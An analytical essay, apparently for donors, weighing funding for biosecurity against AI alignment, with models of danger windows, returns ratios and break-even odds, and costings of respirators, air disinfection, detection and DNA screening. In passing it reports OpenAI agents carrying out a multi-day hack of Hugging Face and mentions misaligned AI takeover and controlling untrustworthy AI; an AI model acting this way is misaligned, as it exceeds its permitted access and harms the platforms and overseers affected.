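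Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because AI will probably automate software research, where progress is quick, before it automates chip production, where progress is slow. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, both its arrival and its takeoff will be slower. But Forethought also says today's approach to AI may be unusually safe because systems learn human values from human writing, which would make an early takeoff less dangerous than the table assumes. On balance, it still expects more takeover risk if timelines are short.

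Short timelines therefore favour biosecurity only if AI can soon help attackers but takes many more years to become good enough, or trusted enough, to protect everyone. A pause in AI development could lead to this situation. If governments stopped work on more powerful systems but left dangerous ones in circulation, takeover risk would fall while the biological risk continued. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years, after a takeoff of a few months, has the least reason to move money from alignment to biosecurity.

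Most donors are unsure how long the window will last. If a donor thinks windows of two and 12 years are equally likely, six-sevenths of the expected biological risk lies in the 12-year case, so they should plan their biosecurity spending mainly for that one.

### What could close the window

Aligned AI could end the danger by helping people find outbreaks sooner and treat them faster. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to summarise thousands of studies in seconds and spot unusual patterns of disease across scattered human, animal and plant health records. Earlier detection is particularly valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every week, an outbreak found ten weeks earlier is about a thousandth of the size.

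*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that the AI models that raise concern also speed up the design of vaccines, antimicrobials and diagnostics, so a blunt restriction on AI in biology gives up some of the protection it is meant to provide. In the formula, such a restriction might lower u and lengthen W.

But the same technology helps attackers, and there are good reasons to think they will gain first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* describes RAND work that found five differences between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker. For example, pathogens copy themselves and spread quickly, while vaccines take time to make and deliver. Attacks are also far cheaper. Snyder-Beattie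 told 80,000 Hours that vaccinating a whole country against one virus might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the virus.

This suggests that the window closes some time after superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is four years away, and manufacturing and delivering protection for most people takes another three. The window is then seven years. If superintelligence arrives in two years instead, the wait for it halves, but the window shrinks by less than a third, to five years. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the larger the share of the window taken up by manufacturing and delivery, and the less another halving of the wait would shorten the window. The delay from manufacturing and delivery would matter less if AI stopped the attackers themselves.

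Dickens doubts that anything short of that would work. He thinks AI can eliminate the risk only by controlling all dangerous science, which in practice means controlling the world, and he doesn't want that either. His argument leaves out defences that work without controlling anybody. Shulman's essay describes a world in which cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robots can immediately contain any new disease, natural or engineered. People could set up these defences in advance, without knowing which pathogen was coming. The present danger would then be a temporary "time of perils".

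Snyder-Beattie also thinks defence wins in the long run, despite its higher cost. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine one person in a box, where an attacker and a defender can each release something into it. The attacker probably wins. Then he imagined ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker can infect only the first. The defender can wall off the other nine, because microbes can't get through walls and filters. Real populations are more like the ten boxes. He is less sure about medicine, where he only hopes that new treatments will beat new pathogens.

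Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the outcome now depends on how fast defenders can respond, since biological AI models are already circulating worldwide. That is too quick to give up on prevention, which also slows attackers. But it does suggest that nobody should count on the period of risk ending by itself when a more capable model appears.

An AI takeover would also end the period in which biological attackers could decide what happens to humanity, so biosecurity keeps its long-term value only if there is no takeover.

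The period of risk might also never end. AI progress might stall at a level that helps attackers, or governments might never pay for the defences. At 0.005% a year, the cumulative risk would reach about 0.5% after a century and keep growing. Accidents would also matter more. Shulman estimates from past laboratory accidents that a large secret programme with catastrophic pathogens would release one within a few decades. If the average wait were 30 years, such a programme would have about a 10% chance of a release within three years and a 63% chance within 30. A few years of lower risk would then be worth much less than a permanent defence, and donors would have longer to build one.

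### How long the window might be

There are few published estimates of the window's length. One biodefence training programme puts the window at "the next 3 to 15 years", but it is unclear whether this is how long the danger will last or when it will come. If it is the length, the same hazard and multiplier as before give a total risk of 0.015% to 0.075%. This fivefold range is much smaller than the hundredfold range for h, so a better estimate of how likely an attack is to be existential would reduce the uncertainty more than a better forecast of AI timelines.

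Forethought considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It doesn't estimate how likely each one is, but it thinks all three are worth planning for. If AI already gives attackers serious help, this automation would come roughly one, nine or 19 years into the window, which would also include the takeoff and the time needed to deliver defences. Taking all three dates seriously therefore means allowing for windows from a few years to more than 20.

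The note also includes two researchers' guesses at the chance, over the next century, of a catastrophe other than an AI takeover or an extreme concentration of power. The researchers were thinking mainly of war and biological weapons.

| Full automation of AI research by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 5% | 4.5% |

Both researchers expect more total risk if AI arrives later, whereas the simplest case for biosecurity on short timelines suggests the opposite. The first thinks more years would allow better policies and defences, but would also let the means of making weapons spread to more people. The second attributes the higher risk to a longer time of perils.

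Between 2027 and 2045 the guesses rise by 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points a year, more than 20 times the 0.005 points in the working figures for biology alone. War probably explains part of the gap, and the researchers also count disasters that humanity survives but with a worse future. The first researcher calls the numbers "illegible guesses", so they are better evidence of which way informed people expect the risk to move than of how large it is.

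### Whether AI work has more leverage on short timelines

Short timelines also affect the value of work on AI, which matters to a funder comparing the two fields. Many people assume they raise it, because takeover is more likely and fewer people are preparing for advanced AI to arrive early. Forethought calls a strategy's expected impact in a given timeline scenario its leverage, and keeps that separate from how likely the scenario is. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one, so even a large reduction achieves little if something else is likely to ruin the future anyway.

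The note's two researchers estimate that a future without takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The researchers estimate a lower value for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

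Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that bar, and should concentrate on shorter timelines. It is less convinced about funders, because if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, a shortage of people will probably limit the field more than a shortage of money, since new organisations need time to hire and train. With more time, donors can expand projects gradually and may be able to pay for large amounts of work by AI systems that humans can still control. Forethought therefore thinks the best opportunities for reducing takeover risk are in timelines of two to ten years, with direct work better suited to the shorter end and funding to the longer end.

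The researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed their ranking of the scenarios. Biological risk has almost no influence on the ranking, since leaving out their row for war, pandemics and similar catastrophes changes the comparison between 2027 and 2035 by only 1% or 2%.

This uncertainty matters less for their point about funders, which depends on how fast organisations can grow. That point weakens the common inference that a donor who expects transformative AI very soon should put every dollar into alignment. But biosecurity also has few experienced people and would have just as little time to train more, so the point isn't yet an argument for funding biosecurity instead.

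## What extra money buys in each field

The returns ratio k compares what the next dollar buys in biosecurity with what it buys in AI safety, so it depends on which useful things still need money. *The four pillars* gives the most detailed list of costs for biosecurity and sets out the plan from Snyder-Beattie's team. The team concentrates on what any pathogen must do to cause a catastrophe, which is to get into people's bodies and spread widely. It doesn't try to list dangerous pathogens and prepare for each one, because a determined attacker could use something that isn't on the list.

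The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The team thinks the first three could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, the team also thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Screening DNA orders is a separate option, meant to stop people from making a weapon.

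### Respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a tight-fitting rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. A good one lets through about 1% of the particles in the air. If two people both wear masks that also filter exhaled air, the number of particles passing from one to the other falls by a factor of 10,000. *The four pillars* estimates that even someone with measles infects at most one person every four minutes or so in a typical workplace. Reducing that rate by a factor of 10,000 would mean at most one infection in about four weeks of continuous contact.

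The physics is solid, but people also have to wear the masks properly and have somewhere safe to take them off. The team expects fear of death to make people wear them. The masks would protect less well against a mirror bacterium living in soil and dust, because the source would not be an infected person who could also wear a mask, so the wearer would have only the hundredfold protection of their own filter.

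The team is aiming for 30 million respirators for critical workers in the United States at a cost of under $500 million, or less than $17 each, but elsewhere in its plan the team assumes a price of up to $50. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a typical price of $20 to $40, so 30 million would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, so a large order might bring the price below $17. Until somebody places such an order, $750 million is a safer guess than $500 million.

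In 2022 the United States had a stockpile of only about 540 million disposable N95 masks for about 50 million essential workers, enough to give each worker one a day for less than 11 days. An equivalent supply of reusable respirators would take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space that the masks need. The federal government bought 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, and at that rate it would need about another 20 years to reach 30 million.

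The plan in *The four pillars* requires the masks to get from a warehouse to workers within 24 hours. One reader doubted that anyone could do this in the middle of a global emergency, and another suggested using the military's logistics agency. The Federation of American Scientists has a better answer, which is to require employers that receive federal preparedness money to keep one respirator per critical worker on site. It estimates that this would cost about $3 per worker a year, or $150 million a year for all 50 million critical workers. A donor could fund a campaign for this requirement, and employers would pay for the masks. If a $5 million campaign had a 10% chance of success, it would buy an expected $15 million worth of protection every year.

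AI progress makes respirators more valuable because it makes attacks more likely without making respirators much less effective, since a pathogen designed with AI still has to get through the filter.

### Clean air indoors

People can't eat or sleep in a respirator, so some buildings also need clean air. Ordinary filters remove particles, while far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that damages microbes. This light barely penetrates living skin or the eye, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. They need little alteration to a building, but somebody has to make and install a great many of them. Even if they kill microbes in a test chamber, they can't prevent every infection, because people who work under them still meet elsewhere. Before paying for lamps nationwide, a donor should want field trials that count infections.

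Triethylene glycol is a cheaper option for emergencies. It is an industrial chemical that seems to kill pathogens as a vapour and seems very safe to breathe. *The four pillars* calculates that American production could treat between 3 billion and 180 billion cubic metres of indoor space all year round. The low end would cover only the country's industrial buildings, while the high end would cover every building twice. The paper calls for more studies of whether the vapour works and is safe.

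The plan also includes a guidebook that would let randomly chosen people turn an ordinary building into a refuge within two weeks, using materials such as household insulation and furnace fans. The aim is to cut the number of pathogens that get in by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The team would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on this and expects to know by the end of 2027 whether it can be done. The money would cover research and testing, but not protecting many buildings. It may still be the best option on the list for a small donor, because governments could learn from a cheap experiment whether a very large programme is worthwhile.

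Like respirators, these methods don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, so AI progress raises their value about as much as it raises the risk.

### Early detection

Masks help only if people know they need to wear them. The worst case is an airborne disease that infects most of the world before it makes anyone seriously ill. Metagenomic sequencing could detect such a disease because it reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or nasal mucus, instead of testing for particular diseases.

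BioWatch, an American programme set up after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, shows the weakness of looking for a fixed list of pathogens. It filters city air and tests the filters for the pathogens on its list. The Department of Homeland Security reports that more than 7 million tests have produced 149 detections, all of naturally occurring microbes.

*The four pillars* aims for a system that recognises any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world, and estimates that a robust early version would cost less than about $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the system has to raise the alarm when about 0.1% of people, or 8 million, have caught the disease. One reader pointed out that growth slows as a disease runs out of people to infect, which would leave about half the world infected after the month. The value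 of early detection also depends on how people respond, and the same reader asked how many would take drastic precautions against something that had made nobody ill.

Cost is a problem in poorer countries. A scientist in Nigeria said that he had a portable sequencer but could hardly afford the supplies to run it, and that much of the country has no central sewers to sample. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detection, suggested paying passers-by a little to swab their own noses, because swabs need less sequencing than sewage.

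AI could make this pillar more effective as well as more necessary. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expects AI to help detect attacks and identify who was responsible. Both matter for deterrence, because states are likely to use biological weapons secretly. But AI would also help attackers design pathogens that are hard to detect. *The four pillars* expects detection to have the advantage in the long run, arguing that it is easier to recognise a dangerous sequence than to create one.

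### DNA screening and the value of controlling materials

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Some companies don't, so the cheapest step is a law requiring them to. Richard Moulange told Rob Wiblin in January 2026 that mandatory screening would pass a cost-benefit test even if only Britain adopted it. His claim rests on an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where he worked, which also campaigns on the subject.

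Progress on screening depends mainly on governments. The European Union has included mandatory screening as an option in its planned Biotech Act. The United States tied screening to federal research money in 2024, but a 2025 executive order required officials to replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Extra money would pay for lobbying and better screening software, and could have an effect within a year or two, or no effect at all.

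We can use screening to estimate how much AI increases the value of controls on materials. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops 80% of novices and 20% of experts, and that novices cause a third of the risk. Suppose also that AI then makes novices ten times as likely to know what to do.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from novices | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Risk from experts | 0.67 | 0.67 |
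| Total risk | 1 | 4 |
| Share that screening prevents | 40% | 70% |
| Risk that screening prevents | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The same controls prevent seven times as much risk as before, because the total risk is four times larger and the share that screening prevents is 1.75 times larger. Only the factor of 1.75 belongs in k. The risk multiplier u already includes the fourfold increase, so putting the whole sevenfold gain into k would count that increase twice.

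The gain in k also depends on how much existential risk novices cause. If they cause only 1% of it, the same tenfold improvement raises the share that screening prevents from 21% to 26%. AI can also weaken the controls. Moulange told Wiblin that AI design tools can already produce sequences that standard screening misses, so the software will need regular and probably expensive upgrades.

### Medical countermeasures

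Vaccines and drugs are the only pillar that could let people return to normal life, but they are also the slowest. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days, and testing, approval and manufacturing took nearly all the remaining time. CGSR expects AI to help develop treatments rapidly, but instant design would have saved less than a week on a vaccine like Moderna's.

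Vaccines that people receive before an attack avoid this delay. Moulange said several vaccines meant to protect against whole families of viruses had reached mid- or late-stage human trials. Governments could give them to soldiers and essential workers in advance, which might also discourage attackers. An engineered virus might still escape these vaccines, and a new family would need a new vaccine.

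Medical development is expensive, and governments spend far more on it than most philanthropic grants could add, so an extra million dollars will generally change more in respirators or air disinfection than in vaccines. There are exceptions when governments withdraw funding. The American health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in 2025, and a donor might rescue a promising project for a fraction of that.

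### The cost of arriving late

If a defence takes L years to deliver and the danger window lasts W years, it covers this share of the window:

share covered = (W − L) ÷ W

A defence that takes three years to prepare covers only half of a six-year window, so it is worth half as much as one that was ready at the start.

| Time to deliver | 3-year window | 6-year window | 12-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
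| 1 year | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 years | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 years | 0% | 17% | 58% |

The formula understates the value of defences that arrive gradually. A stockpile that grows steadily over three years gives half of its full protection on average during those years and all of it afterwards, so it provides 75% of the possible protection over a six-year window. A vaccine, by contrast, provides nothing until regulators approve it. The formula also understates the value of a defence if the danger grows. If the yearly risk rises steadily from zero, three-quarters of the total risk falls in the second half of the window, when a defence that arrives at the midpoint is already in place.

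If an AI takeover happens at a single moment, alignment research that comes out a year later is worthless, whereas biodefence that arrives late still helps in the years that remain. This slightly favours biodefence for a donor who is very unsure about the timing.

The end of 2027 is little more than a year away, and the United States is far short of 30 million respirators. More money could shorten the delay by paying for larger orders, but it can do much less to shorten a clinical trial.

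### Who already spends what

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November), from the grant platform Manifund, lists philanthropic giving to AI safety by funder. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
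| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 total is probably too high. It includes a programme of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, that also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since removed. Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling for all its giving, including animal welfare. Some of the smaller funders also pass on money from the larger ones. A fair estimate is about $1.5 billion, which includes policy work and training as well as alignment research.

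Nobody seems to publish a similar list for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving reported grants of $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, up to September. At that pace, its 2026 total would be a little above $200 million. Other donors give much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of this to AI and 7%, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity. Including the OpenAI Foundation's work on biological threats and other grants, $250 million is a reasonable guess for all philanthropic spending on biosecurity in 2026.

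The comparison reverses once government funding is counted. The Pentagon asked for $1.61 billion for chemical and biological defence in 2026, and BARDA, the American agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures, has about $1 billion a year. These two sums alone are ten times the philanthropic total. The White House proposed cutting BARDA's budget by more than a third in 2026, but Congress refused.

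Much of this money does little against the worst risks. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that nearly half the budget of the US Strategic National Stockpile had gone to anthrax vaccine for a decade, which would not help against a new disease.

Public spending on AI safety is smaller and harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund worth over £27 million, but companies and philanthropists supply part of it. AI companies don't publish comparable budgets for their own safety research.

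### Estimating the returns ratio

With logarithmic returns, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the field already spends. If t is the share of the risk that a doubling removes and S is current spending, the share that an extra dollar removes is about 1.44 × t ÷ S. Dividing the figure for biosecurity by the figure for AI gives

k = (t for biosecurity ÷ t for AI) × (S for AI ÷ S for biosecurity)

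The returns ratio is therefore relative tractability multiplied by relative spending. If both fields are equally tractable, k depends only on which spending a donor counts. Nobody knows how much relevant AI safety spending comes from AI companies and governments, so the table uses $500 million as a placeholder.

| Spending counted | Biosecurity | AI safety | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 5.4 |
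| All philanthropy in 2026 | $250 million | $1.5 billion | 6 |
| Philanthropy, the placeholder, and a tenth of the two American budgets | $510 million | $2 billion | 3.9 |
| Philanthropy, the placeholder, and all of the two American budgets | $2.9 billion | $2 billion | 0.7 |

The third row is the most sensible because a donor should count only spending that buys the same things the extra dollar would, and most government biodefence spending does not. The last row is still useful because it shows that biosecurity looks neglected only if most government money is left out.

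Tractability is harder to estimate. Suppose the biosecurity plan costs $1 billion over four years, about what philanthropists would spend anyway at the present rate. The plan would then double philanthropic spending on biosecurity, and if it halves the biological risk, t is 50%. If doubling AI safety spending would cut AI risk by 10%, biosecurity is five times as tractable, and k is 30 using the philanthropic figures.

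That is close to the best case for biosecurity. The estimate that the plan would halve the risk comes from the team that designed it and pays for much of it, and it assumes that workers get the masks in time and governments act on warnings. If the plan removed 20% of the risk, k would be 12, and if it also missed half of the danger window, k would be 6. The 10% figure for AI is only a guess.

Respirators provide a check that doesn't assume logarithmic returns. At $25 each, $1 million buys 40,000, or 1/750 of the full stockpile of 30 million. If the full stockpile would cut existential biological risk by 20%, and each mask helps equally, $1 million cuts it by 0.027%. For AI, $1.5 billion of existing spending and a t of 10% give a cut of 0.0096% per million dollars, so the percentage cut from respirators is about 2.8 times as large. That ratio could be lower, because a stockpile that covers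 the United States leaves most of humanity unprotected. But one country that kept its industry and scientists could help the rest recover, which matters a great deal to a donor who cares mainly about extinction.

The defences also overlap. A strategy from RAND (2026) for pandemics at least ten times as bad as COVID-19 combines nine measures. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said this was because attackers could get round any one of them. If each measure independently stopped half of the remaining risk, the first would remove 50% of the original risk, the second 25% and the fourth about 6%. A donor therefore can't add up estimates for masks, clean air and detection that were each made as if the others didn't exist.

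A working figure for k is 5, with a plausible range of 1 to 30. The spending ratio supports a figure near 5 fairly well. The range is wide mostly because the evidence on tractability is poor in both fields.

### What the next dollar does for alignment

AI safety funding has roughly tripled in a year. If returns are logarithmic and tractability hasn't changed, a dollar in 2026 does about a third as much as in 2025. But biosecurity grants have grown at a similar rate, so this leaves k roughly unchanged.

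More money could follow. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns that AI safety may be heading for a funding shock and cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year, which is more than it gets now. The money has been slow to appear. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. If new donors arrive and mostly choose AI, k will rise.

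Coefficient Giving recently committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It also encourages the groups it supports to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. These are real uses for money, but some of the spending on higher salaries only moves the same researchers between employers. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, so other donors could fund some of these.

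A small donor can't match an AI company's computing budget or its early access to its own models, so outside money adds most where the company has a conflict of interest or no commercial reason to act. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation into how OpenAI agents came to carry out a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI couldn't have provided that kind of check through internal research, however much it spent.

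Automated alignment research could make extra money more useful, because a donor who can't find ten more good researchers could buy computing time for AI systems to do the work. But people would still have to check the results, particularly if the systems doing the research are the ones whose alignment is in doubt. If checking a result takes a person a tenth as long as producing it, automation can multiply a team's output by ten at most. Beyond that, more computing power adds only unchecked results, and extra money would be better spent on improving the ways of checking.

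This makes alignment grants hard to time. A dollar might buy much more research in two years than it does today, which favours saving. Coefficient Giving argues for spending now, because a group that starts now will be ready to use later money well. That argument is stronger for building teams and methods of checking than for buying research that an AI system could soon do cheaply.

### Money or people

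Some people who follow both fields say that biosecurity already has a plan and the money to carry it out, and mainly lacks people who can run a large project without supervision. They add that these people don't need a background in biology. If they are right, k is misleading for grants, because using it means assuming that someone is always available to spend the money.

Suppose biosecurity has 20 people who can each run a $10 million project, and donors have $300 million ready. The projects can use only $200 million, so further donations would achieve nothing until more capable people joined the field, each of whom could put another $10 million to work. The right response to the growing danger would then be to move workers into biosecurity and leave the grants where they are.

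There is decent evidence that biosecurity is short of people. In its call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving said that people with exciting ideas are often too slow to ask for funding. It asked for expressions of interest of no more than 500 words and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure their project fitted. Funders with more good applications than money don't usually do this. In September its leadership wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, but this included AI safety. A shortage in both fields lowers the value of money in both, so we can infer little about k from it.

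The claim that biosecurity has enough money is less convincing. In April Coefficient Giving expected to make more than $100 million of biosecurity grants during 2026, and by September it had passed $150 million. It could hardly have made the extra grants if the field had run out of people to fund. The Nigerian scientist with the idle sequencer had also applied unsuccessfully for money to look for pathogens in the sewage of military barracks. At the team's own optimistic prices, the first three pillars would cost up to $1 billion, several times what donors give in a year.

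The two fields also need people with different skills. Much alignment research requires years of training in machine learning, while buying respirators or testing air filters requires someone good at logistics. A capable manager with no technical background may therefore contribute more in biosecurity, even if an extra dollar does more good in alignment.

Donors can partly avoid the staff shortage by choosing projects that need a lot of money but few people. A small team can order 30 million respirators almost as easily as 3 million, whereas a detection network needs staff in every city it covers. Donors can also pay for recruitment and training, but a newcomer who needs two years to learn the job will miss a third of a six-year window.

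## How large the uplift must be

Nobody knows how much AI raises the chance of an existential biological catastrophe, but a donor can work out how large the increase would have to be for biosecurity to be a better use of money than alignment. If the chance only has to double, fairly weak evidence that AI helps people cause such a catastrophe should be enough to shift funding to biosecurity, but if it has to rise 500-fold, further laboratory trials will hardly affect the decision.

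Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used this kind of reasoning to ask whether faster science does more harm than good by making engineered viruses possible. He calculated that science would still be worth accelerating if the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of people a year and could not end civilisation. The forecasts he trusts most are well below that level, so his answer depends mainly on how likely civilisation is to end. The choice between biosecurity and alignment depends on much the same thing.

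### When biosecurity beats alignment

Let A be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and B the probability of one from biology, both over the same period. If the two risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving both is

survival = (1 − A) × (1 − B)

Suppose an extra dollar can cut AI risk by a tiny share a of its current size, or cut biological risk by a share b. The returns ratio k is b ÷ a. Spending the dollar on AI raises the chance of survival by a × A × (1 − B), while spending it on biosecurity raises it by b × B × (1 − A). Biosecurity therefore does more good when

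k > [A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [B ÷ (1 − B)]

Each square bracket contains a probability written as odds, so k must exceed the odds of an AI catastrophe divided by the odds of a biological one.

For example, if A is 25% and B is 2%, humanity has a 73.5% chance of surviving both. A grant that cuts AI risk by 0.1%, from 25% to 24.975%, raises that chance by 0.0245 percentage points. A biosecurity grant of the same size would have to cut biological risk by about 1.6%, from 2% to 1.967%, to do as much good. The break-even k is therefore about 16.

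The correct figure is higher than 12.5, the result of dividing 25% by 2%, because preventing a pandemic saves the future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. The risk from AI removes a quarter of the gains from biosecurity, while the risk from pandemics removes only 2% of the gains from alignment.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derive a rule for any number of independent risks. They divide the chance of surviving each risk by its addressability (how much a given sum of money reduces it) and show that money should go first to the risk with the lowest result. With two risks, this is the same as comparing k with the ratio of the odds.

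They also tested whether people follow the rule. In one experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. A donor who splits a budget equally between AI and biosecurity because both seem important may be making the same mistake. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce overall existential risk.

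The correction for other risks is small when those risks are small. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga calculated that if one risk is 10% and another is 1%, removing one percentage point from the larger risk does 10% more good than removing it from the smaller. The difference is 31% if the larger risk is 25% and the smaller is 2%. If the larger risk is 40% instead, the difference is 63%, which is too much to ignore.

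The break-even also suggests how the world should divide its money. Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* that spending on equally tractable risks should be proportional to each one's share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he gives no proof. A version of the rule does follow if returns are logarithmic. In that case k is AI spending divided by biosecurity spending, so the last dollar does equal good in both fields when spending is proportional to each risk's odds rather than its probability. For an AI risk of 25% and a biological risk of 2%, AI safety should get about 16 times as much as biosecurity.

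The critique's better objection is that the two fields may not be equally tractable. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody can say precisely how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If biosecurity is more tractable, it should get more than its proportional share.

### Cotra's comparison

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20% to 30% and from biology at roughly 1% to 3%. The returns ratio required for biosecurity to be the better use of money depends heavily on where in those ranges the two risks fall.

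| AI risk | Biological risk | k that biosecurity needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8 |
| 25% | 2% | 16 |
| 30% | 1% | 42 |

The working figure for k, 5, is too low in every row, but the top of its plausible range, 30, is high enough in every row except the last.

Philanthropists give AI safety about six times as much as biosecurity, so at the midpoints biosecurity would have to be about 2.7 times as tractable to be the better use of the next dollar. If doubling AI safety spending would cut AI risk by 10%, doubling biosecurity spending would have to cut biological risk by at least 27%. The four-pillar plan is meant to cut it by half. A donor who accepts Cotra's probabilities and expects the plan to achieve at least a little over half of that reduction could reasonably choose biosecurity.

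That donor should not move everything to biosecurity, because k falls as biosecurity spending rises. Suppose k is now 30 because biosecurity is five times as tractable and AI safety gets six times as much money. Philanthropists give the two fields a combined total of about $1.75 billion a year. Moving about $160 million of that to biosecurity would lower k to 16, and the next dollar would then do equally well in either field.

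Cotra recommended moving people rather than money. She thought a number of generalists, who are good at operations, analysis and getting things done, should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, because it was much more neglected and offered plenty of straightforward practical work, which was harder to find in AI outside technical safety. She thought the move would particularly suit people with a background in engineering or the physical sciences, and people who want clear feedback on technical problems but are a poor fit for machine-learning research. She also said that biosecurity was not her field and that she was partly deferring to Andrew Snyder-Beattie on the size of the risk.

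Her advice is compatible with her probabilities even if k for money is only 5, because k for a career compares what one particular person would achieve in each field. Someone whose skills count for four times as much in biosecurity as in AI, relative to what money buys in each, has a personal k of 20, which is above the 16 needed at the midpoints. An excellent machine-learning researcher might have a k below 1.

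Others have given similar advice. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, felt confident that generalists looking for their next job should at least strongly consider biosecurity, though he had not thought about it much. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* recommends that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people choose biosecurity. Its author also agreed that the case for existential risk is stronger for misaligned AI than for biology. Both recommendations are about where people should work, so donors can't treat them as estimates of k for grants.

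### Counting AI's help twice

A simple but questionable way to estimate biological risk is to multiply Cotra's 2% by a forecast of how much AI will help attackers. With a multiplier of five, the risk rises to 10% and the required k drops from 16 to 3. A donor who thinks k is 5 would then switch to biosecurity.

This is a mistake if the 2% already includes AI's help, and it probably does. When Eli Lifland asked about this, Cotra guessed that the estimate covers people who use chatbots or biological design tools to invent worse weapons and then release them, deliberately or by accident. She said it also reflects Snyder-Beattie's fairly short timelines. It leaves out misaligned AI systems that use biological weapons as part of a takeover.

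If biological risk is 2% after AI has multiplied it by five, the risk without AI would be 0.4%, and biosecurity would need a k of 83. AI's effect on the risk lowers the required k to 16. A donor who multiplies the 2% by five again counts that effect twice, which lowers the required k to 3.

The two risks must also be measured over the same period. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against using cumulative risk where the risk in a particular period is needed, and against ignoring background risk. The break-even calculation accounts for the background risk from AI by using odds. But Snyder-Beattie gave his 1% to 3% as a lifetime risk, while many people expect the risk from AI to come within about ten years. If a 2% risk were spread evenly over 40 years, 0.5% would fall within the next ten, and biosecurity would need a k of 66 to compete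 with a 25% AI risk over the same decade. Since Snyder-Beattie's estimate reflects short timelines, more of the biological risk probably comes early than an even spread implies, but the published figures don't show how much more.

### Solving for the multiplier

A donor who wants to see the effect of AI help should start from the hazard without it. AI can't multiply all of that hazard. For example, it doesn't help natural pandemics, or cause accidents in laboratories that make no use of it. Let s be the share of the yearly hazard h that AI can multiply, and let u apply only to that share. (An earlier formula used s for the novices' share of epidemics. Here it covers everyone AI could help.) Over a danger window of W years, the biological risk is about

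B = h × W × [(1 − s) + s × u]

Setting k equal to the ratio of the odds gives the biological risk at which the two fields break even:

required B = odds of A ÷ (k + odds of A)

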